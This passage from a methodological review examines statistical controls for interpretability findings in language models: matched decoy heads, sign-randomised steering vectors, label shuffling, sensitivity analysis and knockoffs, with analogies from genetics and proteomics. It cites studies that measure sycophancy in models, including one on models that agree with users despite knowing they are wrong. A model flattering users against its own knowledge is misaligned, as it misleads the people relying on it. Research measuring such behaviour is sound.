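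All four sign-randomised directions that beat the CAA vector had cosines between 0.80 and 0.93 with it. They are best seen as noisy copies of that vector, so their success is not evidence that unrelated directions work as well.

The sign-randomisation test's p-value is still valid whatever the cosines are, as long as the signs are exchangeable when the claim is false. But the test may have almost no power to detect a true difference. In the extreme case where all the pairs have the same difference, every sign-randomised direction is, after scaling, either the candidate or its opposite. About half the draws then tie with the candidate, so the p-value is about 0.5 and the test can't detect an effect, even if the candidate controls the behaviour perfectly.

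Directions drawn uniformly at random, by contrast, are easy to tell apart from the candidate, but a small p-value against them shows only that the candidate is not a typical direction.

The assumption that signs are exchangeable also may not hold. In the pairs that Luo and colleagues used, the positive answer always began with "No" and the negative answer with "Yes". Swapping them changes the opening word as well as the sycophancy, so even a clear pass could reflect a direction that favours "No". A later section examines how small a departure from exchangeability would overturn the positive results.

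Luo and colleagues got positive results when they ran the full test on other vectors. A vector that makes the model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector against toxic language passed only in DeepSeek. But these runs randomised the signs differently, with exactly eight plus and eight minus signs in every block of 16 pairs. In the example with a shared direction, balanced signs would cancel the shared part completely, so these controls probably contained less of the candidate.

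Balanced signs also weaken the justification for the p-value. As noted earlier, an exact test requires the allowed sign patterns to form a group with the original. Balanced patterns do not, because the original candidate has a plus sign for every pair and so is not balanced.

The sycophancy vector did worse on new material. Luo and colleagues rebuilt it from a set of factual claims and tested it on 1,024 others. In Qwen3-14B, the vector still moved the score by 0.366 in the intended direction, but about 18% of sign-randomised directions did at least as well.

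### A survey of 109 steering settings

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found much clearer differences between CAA vectors and random directions. The study covered seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer and strength that changed the model's answers most while keeping the loss of accuracy on three general benchmarks within a set limit. Raj then tested the resulting 109 distinct settings on new questions, where steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124.

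For each setting, Raj drew 20 directions of each of three kinds. The first kind was uniformly random and the second was sign-randomised, both with the same length as the CAA vector. The third was uniformly random, with its strength adjusted until its KL divergence on prompts about the other six behaviours was within 10% of the CAA vector's. Raj found a suitable strength for 94.7% of the third kind.

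| Control | Average gain, random directions | Settings where CAA beat the controls' 97.5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| uniform, same length | 0.001 | 96% |
| uniform, same divergence | 0.003 | 84% |
| sign-randomised, same length | 0.001 | 72.5% |

(The second row's average gain, and the percentages for the two uniform controls, are calculated from the results for each model.)

With only 20 draws, beating the 97.5th percentile means beating at least 19 of them. A candidate no different from its controls would do so about 5% to 10% of the time, so all three results are far above chance. Raj calls the percentages descriptive and does not treat them as significance tests. The settings are not independent, because many use the same vector at different strengths.

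These results differ from those of Luo and colleagues, whose CAA vector failed against sign-randomised directions, mostly because Luo and colleagues used a stricter test. In their experiment, 4 of 320 sign-randomised directions beat the CAA vector. If we drew only 20 directions from that family, the chance that none would beat it is (316/320)²⁰, or 78%, and the chance that at most one would is 97%. The CAA vector would therefore very probably have passed Raj's test. Raj's pass rate of 72.5% is compatible with many vectors having sign-randomised counterparts that perform about as well.

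Average gains can't reveal such rivals, because the cosines of sign-randomised directions are spread symmetrically around zero. Draws that resemble the candidate cancel out those that resemble its opposite, so the average gain would be near zero whether A was 0.1 or 0.9.

There is a similar explanation for why Raj's uniform directions had almost no average effect, while Luo and colleagues' had a quarter of the candidate's effect. Raj steered each behaviour both up and down and counted any change the intended way as a gain. If any disturbance raised the measured rate of a behaviour by 0.03, it would count as +0.03 when the aim was to raise the rate and −0.03 when the aim was to lower it, so the average would be zero. The studies also used different scores and doses, so this may not be the whole explanation.

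In both studies, sign-randomised directions were the hardest to beat. Raj describes matching on divergence as the stronger control, and it was harder to beat than matching on length alone. But the divergence-matched directions were still uniformly random, so they were nearly perpendicular to the candidate. Changing how the direction was drawn made more difference than changing how its strength was set.

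Similarity to a steering vector does not always predict a similar effect. Raj also steered each behaviour with the vectors for the other six, at a fixed strength relative to the length of the stream. The cosine between two behaviours' vectors only weakly predicted how much one behaviour's vector would change the other behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.29). The correlation was 0.94 among Luo and colleagues' sign-randomised directions, which came from the same pairs as the candidate and covered almost the full range of cosines. Vectors for different behaviours can be similar because they share a direction that affects neither behaviour.

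CAA beat its sign-randomised controls in between 53% (Llama 3.1) and 96% (Llama 2) of settings. Either the Llama 3.1 vectors are less effective relative to unrelated directions, or their pairs agree more closely, so the controls contain more of the candidate. The second explanation is plausible because the two models differed much less against uniform directions of the same length (91% and 96%). Computing A for each vector would help decide between the two explanations.

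## What remains unjustified after matching?

Suppose a candidate has a larger effect than every decoy matched to it on layer and contribution norm. Those two attributes can't explain the gap, but any other difference between the candidate and its decoys still might. Researchers who study smoking face the same difficulty, because they can't randomly assign people to smoke. Some of their methods also work for networks.

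### Attributes that nobody measured

Two heads in one layer can write equally long vectors and still differ in how strongly later layers respond, or in how well other heads make up for their loss. An unmeasured attribute biases the comparison by roughly

(change in effect per unit of the attribute) × (candidate's value − decoys' average value).

Suppose a candidate and its decoys all write vectors of length 10, but later layers are more sensitive to what the candidate writes. Removing the candidate raises the loss by 0.04 nats per unit of length and removing a decoy raises it by 0.01, so removing the candidate does four times as much damage. If later layers are just as sensitive to the candidate on every other kind of text, this gap is not evidence that the candidate has a role in this particular task.

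If the matched attributes determined a set's effect, all the matched decoys would have similar effects, so the spread among them indicates how much the matching has left open. *Inherited Heads* drew five sets of 29 heads in Ultravox, with the same number of heads in each layer, and their steering accuracy ranged from 0.008 to 0.650. Across 240 layer-matched sets, Kadir and Sonntag found that five summaries of the heads' attention to the image together explained only 3% of the variance in steering scores. In *Borrowed Geometry*, four attributes explained 15% of the variance in damage. Matching on attributes that predict so little of the effect can remove only a small part of any bias.

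However, the comparison can be unbiased even when effects are hard to predict. A hidden attribute causes bias only if it is related both to the effect and to how the researcher selected the candidate. If effects vary for reasons unrelated to the selection, the decoys' effects spread out and the test becomes harder to pass, but the p-value stays valid. The objection is therefore much stronger when researchers select heads for their large effects, as Huang did, because such heads will tend to have every attribute that makes effects large, including those nobody measured.

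A narrow spread in the random sets' scores also limits which hidden attributes could plausibly explain a candidate's score. In Kadir and Sonntag's masking test, random sets had almost no effect, so an unmeasured attribute could explain the two strongest candidates' scores only if ordinary heads in the same layers almost entirely lacked it.

### Matching away the effect

Researchers can also match on too much. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) forms matched groups of people using attributes measured before treatment. Matching on something that the treatment changed could hide its effect. If we compared patients who took a blood pressure drug with untreated patients who had the same blood pressure afterwards, the drug would appear not to lower blood pressure.

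A head's role can similarly change the attributes on which researchers match it. Suppose a head copies repeated words. It therefore writes long vectors when text repeats, and those vectors raise the probability of the right word, so vector length is a step between the head's role and its effect. Other heads write long vectors on all text, which also makes their effects larger and may make a search more likely to pick them. Researchers match on length to remove this second source of large effects, but if they measure length on repeated text, they also remove the first.

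For example, suppose the copying head writes vectors of length 2 on ordinary text and 10 on repeated text, and that removing any head raises the loss by 0.02 nats per unit of length. Removing the copying head then raises the loss on repeated text by 0.20 nats. Removing a control head that writes vectors of length 10 on repeated text has the same effect, so the copying head looks no more important than the control. Removing a control head that writes vectors of length 2 on all text raises the loss by only 0.04 nats, and the difference of 0.16 nats comes from the copying head's response to repetition.

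Researchers usually address this by measuring the attributes on unrelated inputs, where the role should have little influence on them, but they may then match on the wrong quantity. Kadir and Sonntag measured attention to the image from the last token of the prompt, on 200 unrelated images. When they blocked their strongest set of heads from attending to the image, but only at the question and answer options, its score was 0.140, slightly higher than when they blocked it everywhere. When they blocked it only at the last token, the score was 0.000. So they had matched heads on attention at a position where blocking made no difference, and two heads that attend to the image equally from the last token may attend to it very differently from the question.

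This also weakens the earlier evidence against image attention as an explanation. Blocking the 100 heads that attend most to the image had no effect, but Kadir and Sonntag ranked those heads by the same last-token measure, so attention from the question's tokens to the image remains a possible explanation.

Matching on that attention during the task would control for too much, because Kadir and Sonntag selected their strongest sets by how much the question's tokens attend to the right picture. A compromise would be to match on how much the question's tokens attend to images when the question is unrelated to them. Decoys matched this way would attend to images about as much as the candidate does in general, leaving open whether the candidate attends to the relevant picture when the question depends on it.

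### When the decoys have the same role

Every decoy is a working part of a trained network, so the matched null hypothesis is that the candidate has no more effect than the decoys. This can be true even if all of them have a large effect. If six of a layer's 12 heads copy words equally well, none of the six will differ much from the other 11 heads as a group, and a comparison restricted to the six would find no difference. A null result against matched decoys is therefore not evidence that the candidate has no effect.

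*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) concludes that same-layer decoys are too loose a control for candidates concentrated in the first layer. It drew ten matched sets of heads for each of several tasks in models with about a billion active parameters. Removing any five first-layer heads did serious damage, which the paper attributes to their role in processing the input. For one task in Pythia 1B, the selected heads were spread over five later layers, and removing random heads from those layers had almost no effect. A first-layer candidate therefore has to do far more damage than a later one to pass the same test.

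In a large candidate set, the decoys may even be partly the same heads. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examined a community of 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads. Because the community includes more than half of the heads in 17 layers, no layer-matched control can avoid it. The results depended heavily on the control:

| Heads ablated in Pythia-2.8B | Share of the gain on repeated text destroyed |
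|---|---|
| the community | 97.1% |
| layer-matched control, sharing 222 heads with the community | 90.5% |
| control of the same size, drawn from the other heads | 2.9% |

The layer-matched control did almost as much damage as the community. Heads outside the community hardly matter in the bottom row, so the control probably did its damage through the 222 heads it shares with the community. The comparison shows that half of the community is nearly as important as all of it.

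But a decoy can cause damage without sharing the candidate's role. In GPT-Neo, the layer-matched control destroyed 97.1% of the gain and the size-matched control 63.5%. The paper links this to a fragile residual stream, where one dimension holds 43% of the variance. Testing the decoys on other behaviours can help separate a shared role from general fragility, because removing heads that only handle repetition should do little harm to the model's performance on ordinary text.

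*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) shows how to word a conclusion from such tests. It compared a set of copying heads with 200 sets of similar heads from the same layers. In one model, ablating the copying heads had an effect of 1.092, while the matched sets ranged from −0.023 to 0.056. In another comparison, the copying heads had an effect of 0.240, but at least one matched set reached 0.250. The paper calls the heads specific "relative to the tested feature-matched control family". The matched set that reached 0.250 might contain copying heads that the selection missed. If so, its large effect would be evidence for the copying mechanism rather than against it. Researchers can check this by seeing where the heads in the most damaging matched sets attend.

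### Sets whose members match one by one

A set of five heads has 26 subsets of two or more heads, and each can have an effect that its smaller subsets would not predict. Matching the heads one by one addresses at most the five individual effects.

In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) measured the effect of ablating each of the 31 subsets of five-head sets in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In Mistral, ablating five heads one at a time lowered the log-probability of correct answers about digits by a total of 0.72 nats (calculated from Quirke's figures), but ablating them together lowered it by only 0.54. In Qwen, one of the five arithmetic heads accounted for 0.26 of the set's joint effect of 0.36. Two sets can therefore have the same joint effect even if one depends on a single head and the other on all five.

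Components can also have a larger effect together than their separate effects would predict. Kadir and Sonntag took 71 to 91 heads that two selection methods had both chosen and blocked them from attending to the image. These shared heads scored about 0.03 above random sets in each of three comparisons. If every head contributed equally, random subsets of 9 to 29 of the same heads would score between about 0.004 and 0.012, but they averaged between −0.004 and 0.000. The scores are noisy, but this is what we would expect if the remaining heads can make up for the loss of a few.

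Researchers can instead match whole sets on a joint measurement, such as how much ablating each set changes the output on unrelated text. Gong and colleagues did something similar for the name movers. This requires an ablation for every possible decoy set, and it still can't match cooperation between heads unless some random sets contain heads that cooperate. A researcher may also not want to match on cooperation if the claim is that the heads work together. A researcher who claims only that the heads matter individually can avoid the problem by averaging their individual effects, as Huang did.

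### When matching schemes disagree

Different reasonable ways to match the same candidate can give different results, as happened with the Gemma head and with the steering test of Kadir and Sonntag. A researcher who tries several and reports only the most favourable result will label too many components as special.

Some disagreements between matching methods are only noise. When Kadir and Sonntag blocked heads from attending to the image, one set of heads beat all 20 attention-matched random sets (p = 0.048) but only 19 of the 20 layer-matched ones (p = 0.095). These results differ by a single random set, so drawing more sets would probably settle the disagreement.

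If the researcher fixes the scheme before seeing any results, the choice can't depend on them. Luo and colleagues fixed their three families of random directions, the significance level and the number of draws in advance. They reinterpreted their negative verdict but did not change it when a later analysis showed how similar the sign-randomised directions were to the candidate. A scheme fixed in advance can still be wrong, for example if it takes decoys from the wrong layers.

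Another option is to correct for the choices the researcher could have made. Bektursun's *Borrowed Geometry* did this for the four heads with high word-matching scores. It shuffled the scores 10,000 times and, after each shuffle, kept the best result from three kinds of attention score and three cut-offs. This correction raised the probability of such a match by chance from 0.0013 to 0.013. The shuffles still ignored layers, as the original calculation did.

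A researcher can also report every scheme and rely on the largest p-value. This is valid as long as at least one scheme makes the candidate and its decoys exchangeable, even if nobody knows which one. When the claim is false, that scheme's p-value is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time, and the largest p-value can't be lower than it. Luo and colleagues used the same logic when they required a steering vector to pass against all three families. Relying on the largest p-value reduces power, because a true finding will fail if one scheme's matching removes the effect or its decoys include half of the candidate.

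### How much hidden bias would overturn the result?

No matching scheme can include attributes that nobody has measured. The statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed asking how strong a hidden bias would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Lin and colleagues describe his model for one treated person matched with several controls, and we can apply it to one candidate matched with m decoys.

Each of the m + 1 components has a weight between 1 and Γ. The weight represents all the unmeasured attributes that make the researcher more likely to select that component. The probability that a component became the candidate is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. If Γ is 1, every component had the same chance and the ordinary p-value applies. If Γ is 2, unmeasured attributes could have made one component up to twice as likely to be selected as another.

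Now suppose that the candidate has the largest effect. The hidden bias could best explain this if the component with the largest effect had weight Γ and all the others had weight 1. Its probability of selection would then be Γ/(Γ + m), so

p ≤ Γ/(Γ + m).

| Number of decoys, all with smaller effects | Γ = 1 | Γ = 2 | Γ = 10 | Largest Γ with p ≤ 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.050 | 0.095 | 0.345 | 1 |
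| 250 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.038 | about 13 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 | about 53 |

With 19 decoys, a result that is just significant has no margin for hidden bias. If k decoys do at least as well as the candidate, the bound becomes (k + 1)Γ/((k + 1)Γ + m − k). This follows from the formula for larger groups in *Combining Broad and Narrow Case Definitions in Matched Case-Control Studies* (2021).

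Drawing more decoys makes the result look more robust, but only if some finite Γ describes how the researcher chose the candidate. In the invented model with 144 heads, the selection rule picked only early heads, so late heads had no chance of selection and no finite Γ fits. The same is true when a researcher ranks all heads by their effects and takes the top five. Rosenbaum's method is better suited to candidates selected by a separate score that may be accidentally related to the effect.

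Bias can also build up across the members of a set. If hidden attributes can change each head's odds of selection by a factor of 1.026, they can change the odds for a set of 100 heads by a factor of up to 1.026¹⁰⁰, or about 13. In the worst case, a bias of less than 3% per head is therefore enough to eliminate the table's margin for 250 decoys.

Luo and colleagues applied a sensitivity analysis to pairs of contrasting activations, where hidden bias affects which member of a pair counts as positive. *Confounding Heterogeneity in Multivariate Sensitivity Analysis for Observational Studies* (2026) explains that the probability of the favourable order in each pair can be as high as Γ/(1 + Γ), which is 52.4% instead of 50% when Γ = 1.10. None of the three steering vectors that had passed their full test remained significant at this value of Γ.

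Such a small bias can matter because it applies to every pair. With 100 pairs and independent signs, a particular pattern of signs could be up to (0.524/0.5)¹⁰⁰, or about 105, times as likely as with fair coin flips. The crudest bound multiplies the p-value by the same factor, turning 0.001 into about 0.1. Luo and colleagues call their bound conservative, so the three results might remain significant under a tighter analysis. But there is some evidence that the signs are not exchangeable. In a related experiment, activations differed systematically with the truth of the statement or the prompt template in 19 of 30 tests planned in advance.

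The worst case is also often implausible. Lin and colleagues re-analysed 122 matched pairs from a lung cancer study. Exactly one man in each pair had died of the disease, and in 110 pairs he was the smoker. By Rosenbaum's method, a hidden cause could overturn the result if it changed the odds of smoking by a factor of 5.6. This assumes that every man who died had the hidden cause and none of their partners did. When Lin and colleagues limited each man's probability of having it to between 10% and 90%, the factor rose to 14.5. Likewise, a hidden attribute of attention heads would rarely be present in exactly the heads with the largest effects.

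To judge whether a particular Γ is plausible, researchers can compare it with the influence of measured attributes on selection. If heads whose contributions have a large norm are three times as likely to be selected as other heads in their layer, a hidden attribute that influenced selection as much as norm does would correspond to a Γ of about 3. *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) also uses the imbalance that remains in measured attributes after matching to rule out some patterns of hidden bias.

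### A larger effect is not a mechanism

Even a perfectly matched comparison shows only that the candidate has a larger effect than the controls. Researchers usually go further and make claims about what a head computes. Quirke tested whether the standard evidence supports such claims, using simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times.

Quirke first looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one type of question more than on the others, and found clearly selective sets of five heads in 13 of 18 combinations of model and question type. In the combinations where Quirke compared the selected sets with random ones, the selected sets were unusual. Simple classifiers could identify the question type from the five heads' activations with 76% to 93% accuracy. Quirke then ablated heads and restored their original activations at certain positions to find out where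 the model needed them.

One head in Qwen's first layer did well on all these tests. It was the top head in a set of five whose removal lowered the log-probability of correct answers about clock times by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats for any other kind of question. Restoring the head's activation at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer repaired only 6%. One natural interpretation is that the head helps the model decide whether to add or subtract the hours.

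To test this, Quirke took the head's activations from a prompt that required addition and inserted them into a matched prompt that required subtraction. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209. This does not show that the insertion transferred addition, because the rise was 1.338 in the control, where the inserted activations came from another prompt that required the same computation as the target. The insertion had moved general information about the source prompt, and the scores of irrelevant answers also rose.

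Quirke lists eight heads or sets of heads that were necessary while the model processed the prompt, but none transferred a computation cleanly. In Mistral, for instance, restoring one head repaired all the damage to performance on questions about dates, but moving its activations to another prompt changed the score of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001.

*Borrowed Geometry* reports a similar result with a control matched on magnitude. On the associative-recall task, replacing one head's activations with those from another input lowered the accuracy of the model's original answer from 94% to 56%. The same replacement in the control head left accuracy at 94%, so the first head matters more than its control. But when the first head's activations were replaced, the model matched the other input's answer only 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so the head did not carry the information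 needed to produce that answer.

These failures don't prove that no component carries the computation. Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls in only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The method can detect some transferable states. A vector known to represent a task raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open, but it never overrode a prompt that explicitly asked for the opposite. In a small model trained for the purpose, the method overrode the prompt in one of three training runs, succeeding 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the best random vector of the same length. The other two runs had not formed a state strong enough to test.

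Transfer may also be too strict a requirement for some heads. When Quirke inserted activations from an addition prompt, the target prompt still contained the words calling for subtraction, and every other head could read them. A head that contributes to addition alongside several others might therefore fail this test. But a head that only helps keep the numbers and format of the question available to later layers would also fail, and removing it could still do far more damage than removing any matched decoy.

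## Can something other than the component be randomised?

Every control so far compares the candidate with other components, so the researcher has to argue that those components are comparable. Shuffling the data labels avoids this. Suppose a researcher wants to find heads that matter more on repeated text than on ordinary text. The prompts come in pairs, one with a repeat and one without. The researcher ablates each head on every prompt, averages the difference in ablation effect within pairs, and picks the five heads with the largest averages. For the control, the researcher swaps the labels in each pair with probability one half, repeats the whole search, and records the score of the five heads it now picks. After many repetitions, the rank of the original score among the shuffled scores gives a Monte Carlo p-value. Sign randomisation applies the same idea to steering vectors.

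If the search tends to pick early heads or heads that write long vectors, the shuffled searches will too. Suppose that no head in the invented 144-head model behaves differently on repeated text. The 24 early heads have larger effects on all text, so their effects probably also vary more between prompts. With 100 pairs, noise might give the average difference an SD of 0.05 for an early head and 0.01 for a late one. The search will then usually pick five early heads, whose differences average about 0.066.

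| Control | Average score | SD | Candidate's distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| random fives from all 144 heads | 0 | 0.010 | 6.7 SDs |
| random fives from the 24 early heads | 0 | 0.020 | 3.2 SDs |
| search repeated with shuffled labels | 0.066 | 0.015 | 0 SDs |

The five heads stand out even from random heads in the same layers, because the search picked them as the best of many. They are ordinary compared with the heads the search picks when the labels are shuffled. The shuffled control therefore accounts for both depth and selection, without a separate set of prompts.

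Shuffling does not improve the search itself. A late head with a true difference of 0.03, three times its own noise, would usually rank below a noisy early head. Dividing each head's average by its own SD before ranking would help, as long as the shuffled searches rank heads the same way.

When labels are shuffled as a control, every choice that depended on them has to be made again. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026), which trained classifiers on a model's internal states, shuffled the labels 1,000 times and chose the classifier's settings again each time. It also relabelled all items from the same scenario together, since related items are not independent. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) compared a fitted direction with random directions that matched the covariance of real activations and with directions fitted to shuffled labels by the same procedure, and found the shuffled-label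 control stricter.

Many permutation tests in this field still randomise components. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 most important heads for sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B-IT were also among the top 15 for lying, compared with about one expected by chance. It tested the overlap by shuffling head identities within each layer. The overlap was significant in all eight models tested, so layer does not explain it, but some heads could still appear in both lists because they write long vectors on all text.

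### A search repeated 99 times

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, repeated a head search with shuffled labels. They gave Pythia-410M prompts containing either 50 Bs and 150 Cs or the reverse, and measured how the counts changed its preference between two answer words. Their search shortlisted 192 of the model's 384 heads, tested them one at a time, kept 48, and built a set of at most 12. They then reran all these steps 99 times, each time randomly swapping the high-count and low-count labels within pairs of prompts. The original set scored 2.69 and no set from a shuffled search scored as high, which gives p = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 repetitions.

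Li and colleagues could use the test for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols. With the other three, each count allowed only one prompt, so there was only one distinct pair to swap, and they required at least eight.

Even where label swapping worked, the p-value is weak evidence that the chosen heads are special. The score measures how much of the model's response to the counts those heads account for, so it can't exceed the response. Swapping labels makes that response much smaller. If each of 96 pairs shows a difference of about 3, the average after random swaps has an SD of about 0.3, so hardly any search on swapped labels could score above 1, whichever heads it picked. A set that accounted for half of the original response would have passed easily. An ordinary comparison in the same study gives better evidence, because ablating the chosen heads removed 87% of the response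 on average, while ablating layer-matched random sets removed 7%.

Shuffling labels tests the hypothesis that the labels make no difference anywhere in the model, which is often known to be false. The test also requires the labels to be exchangeable under that hypothesis. For example, if repeated text is easier to predict, ablating almost any head may affect it differently from other text, so the test could reject the hypothesis even if no head is specialised for repetition.

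### Sampling genes or sampling subjects

Geneticists face the same choice when they test whether a set of genes with a shared function is linked to a disease. They measure the activity of thousands of genes in patients and healthy people, then ask whether genes in the set differ between the two groups unusually often. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) distinguishes two ways to calculate the p-value. Gene sampling compares the set with random sets of genes, while subject sampling shuffles the patient and healthy labels among the people.

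Gene sampling treats genes as independent, but genes with a shared function tend to be active together. If one of them differs between the groups by chance, many of the others will too. To measure the resulting error, Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 10,000 genes in two groups of ten people, with no real differences between the groups. They divided the genes into 100 sets of 100, varied the correlation within sets, and generated 5,000 datasets for each correlation.

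| Correlation within sets | False positives at the 5% level | False positives at the 0.1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.06% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 10% |

The damage is worst at strict thresholds, which researchers need when they test many sets.

The p-value from subject sampling indicates whether a result would hold for new people with the same genes, whereas the one from gene sampling concerns new genes in the same people. Goeman and Bühlmann quote a claim that one gene-sampling method could give statistically meaningful results from a single pair of subjects, "without any experimental replication". Similarly, a researcher could ablate five heads on one prompt, find a larger effect than for any of 1,000 random sets and report p = 0.001, without any evidence about other prompts.

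Goeman and Bühlmann recommend subject sampling but point out that it changes the hypothesis. Gene sampling tests a *competitive* hypothesis, that genes in the set differ between the groups no more often than other genes. Shuffling the subjects tests whether any genes in the set differ at all. So many genes differ between cancerous and healthy tissue that almost every set may pass this test. Li and colleagues' result has the same weakness. Some methods calculate a competitive score and shuffle the subjects to get its p-value, but Goeman and Bühlmann warn that this guarantees the error rate only if no gene differs.

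### Random genes and random brain maps

In *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021) measured how much the choice of what to randomise matters in real data. Researchers often correlate a map of a brain property, such as the density of a cell type, with maps of where each gene is active. They then test whether a category of genes matches the brain map better than random genes do.

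Fulcher and colleagues replaced the brain map with random numbers, one for each region, and ran the standard test on 10,000 such maps. When they also scrambled the gene data, the average gene category was significant for 0.002% of maps. With the real gene data, this rose to 1.5% in mice and 1.0% in humans, increases of 875-fold and 582-fold. The categories with the highest rates were significant for about a quarter of the random maps. When neighbouring regions in the random maps had similar values, as they do in real brains, the averages rose to 2.8% in mice and 2.2% in humans.

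The errors were hard to notice because they looked plausible. Genes involved in learning or in connections between neurons are active in similar places, so these gene categories had some of the highest false-positive rates. Categories with higher false-positive rates also appeared more often among published findings.

Fulcher and colleagues then tested 14 real brain maps. Nine had at least one significant category when compared with random genes, one did when compared with random maps, and none did when compared with spatially smooth random maps. For one category and cell type, the uncorrected p-value rose from 0.0000005 to 0.01 to 0.06 across these three comparisons.

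Random genes can also be the stricter control. When the map tested was the density of inhibitory neurons, 149 categories were significant against random maps but only 8 against random genes. Many genes share this map's pattern, so random genes matched it well too. First-layer heads are a strict control for the same reason.

### How far the comparison with genes goes

Prompts correspond to subjects and heads to genes. Heads that respond to the same feature of a prompt will have correlated effects, so their average effect varies more between samples of prompts than the average effect of unrelated heads does. Comparing them with random heads doesn't account for this correlation, just as gene sampling doesn't account for correlation between genes.

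*Gene Set Analysis*, a 2020 review, explains that gene sampling is popular for datasets with few subjects. With a language model, however, a researcher can usually add prompts until the sampling noise is negligible. Adding prompts removes the false positives in Goeman and Bühlmann's simulation, which came entirely from noise, but not the stable differences between early and late heads. Gene sets also come from databases compiled in advance, whereas researchers often choose heads using the data at hand, which is why they have to repeat the selection.

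The nearest equivalent of a random brain map is a random task, and it is unclear what population of tasks to draw from. If researchers already have a circuit for each of several tasks, however, they can shuffle which circuit goes with which task. Suppose that removing circuit i lowers performance on task j by

aᵢ + bⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ is the general damage from removing the circuit, bⱼ is the fragility of the task and cᵢⱼ is specific to the combination. Every pairing uses each circuit once and each task once, so the a and b terms have the same total in all of them. If the true pairing does more total damage than the shuffled ones, the difference comes from the specific terms. Differences in the circuits' depth, size or norm cancel out as long as they only affect general damage.

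The six tasks of Li and Subramani would allow 720 pairings of circuits with tasks, enough for a p-value as low as 0.0014. The researcher needs prompts that were not used to find the circuits, and the effects of circuit and task on damage have to be roughly additive. If they multiply instead, and the most fragile tasks happen to have the most damaging circuits, the true pairing will do more damage than other pairings even if no circuit is specific to its task.

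### Decoys that are built instead of found

Proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, uses decoys. A mass spectrometer breaks up peptides (short pieces of protein) and records a pattern for each, and software looks for the best match in a database. According to *Target-decoy search strategy for increased confidence in large-scale protein identifications* (2007), most search programs return a match even for patterns that have no correct one. Researchers therefore add artificial sequences, called decoys, to the database. Any match to a decoy must be wrong, so if 1,000 matches to real sequences and 10 to decoys score above a threshold, about 10 of the 1,000 are probably wrong too.

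This estimate assumes that an incorrect match is as likely to be to a real sequence as to a decoy, which *A theoretical foundation of the target-decoy search strategy* (2015) calls the Equal Chance Assumption. If incorrect matches went to real sequences twice as often as to decoys, the 10 decoy matches would imply 20 errors. *Challenging targets or describing mismatches?* (2022) notes that little is known about whether the assumption holds, and that filters applied during the analysis can break it. Decoys for heads would face the same risk. If a researcher discards heads with short contributions before testing, and this removes a larger share of the decoys than of the irrelevant candidates, the remaining decoys will understate the number of false findings.

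Statisticians construct similar controls for variables in a regression. Barber and Candès (2014), in *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, introduced artificial copies that let a researcher limit the expected share of false discoveries. A set of knockoffs X̃₁, …, X̃ₚ for the variables X₁, …, Xₚ has to meet two conditions in the later, more general version of the method:

- Swapping any of the variables with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p variables unchanged.
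- Once the original variables are known, the knockoffs carry no further information about the outcome.

The researcher fits a model to all 2p variables and subtracts each knockoff's importance from its original's to get a score Wⱼ. An irrelevant variable is equally likely to beat its knockoff or lose to it, so the number of scores at or below −t estimates how many irrelevant variables score t or more. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below q, the researcher selects the variables with Wⱼ ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

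(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t)/(number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q.

The swap condition is hard to meet because it covers relationships between variables. Shuffling one variable's values across observations preserves its distribution but, as *Null-free False Discovery Rate Control Using Decoy Permutations* (2018) points out, removes its correlations with the other variables. A random head from the same layer fails the condition for a similar reason, because its output may not be related to the other heads' outputs in the same way as the candidate's.

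### Could a head have a knockoff?

*NeuCEPT* (2022) used knockoffs on activations to find important neurons, and *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) used them to find features that predict whether a film review is positive. Enkhbayar recorded the 512 most active of 32,768 features in Pythia-70M on 4,096 sentences and selected 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average.

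That guarantee requires the knockoffs to satisfy the swap condition. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution with the features' estimated covariance, but feature activations are far from normal. One of the top three features was active on only 5.2% of inputs and zero on the rest, whereas a normally distributed knockoff is almost never zero. The two are therefore easy to tell apart, which violates the condition. It is unclear how much this changes the error rate. Enkhbayar also acknowledges that the features are associated with the sentiment labels but need not be causally important.

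Ablation poses a more basic obstacle. Suppose an artificial head's output satisfied the swap condition alongside the outputs of all the real heads. If later layers don't use that output, removing the artificial head has no effect, so ablating even an irrelevant real head with some general effect would change the model more. If later layers do use it, the artificial head changes the model's behaviour and is no longer a neutral copy. Those layers would also respond to it differently, because training adapted them to the real head. A useful knockoff would have to reproduce the real head's general effects, including how other heads compensate for its loss, without its supposed role. Building one would require knowing which effects belong to that role, which is what the experiment is meant to find out, and no general method is evident.

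### Training the network again

The heads in a layer are interchangeable before training, so researchers can train several networks that differ only in their random seed and treat each network as one observation. This tests whether a finding depends on the architecture and training data or on a single run.

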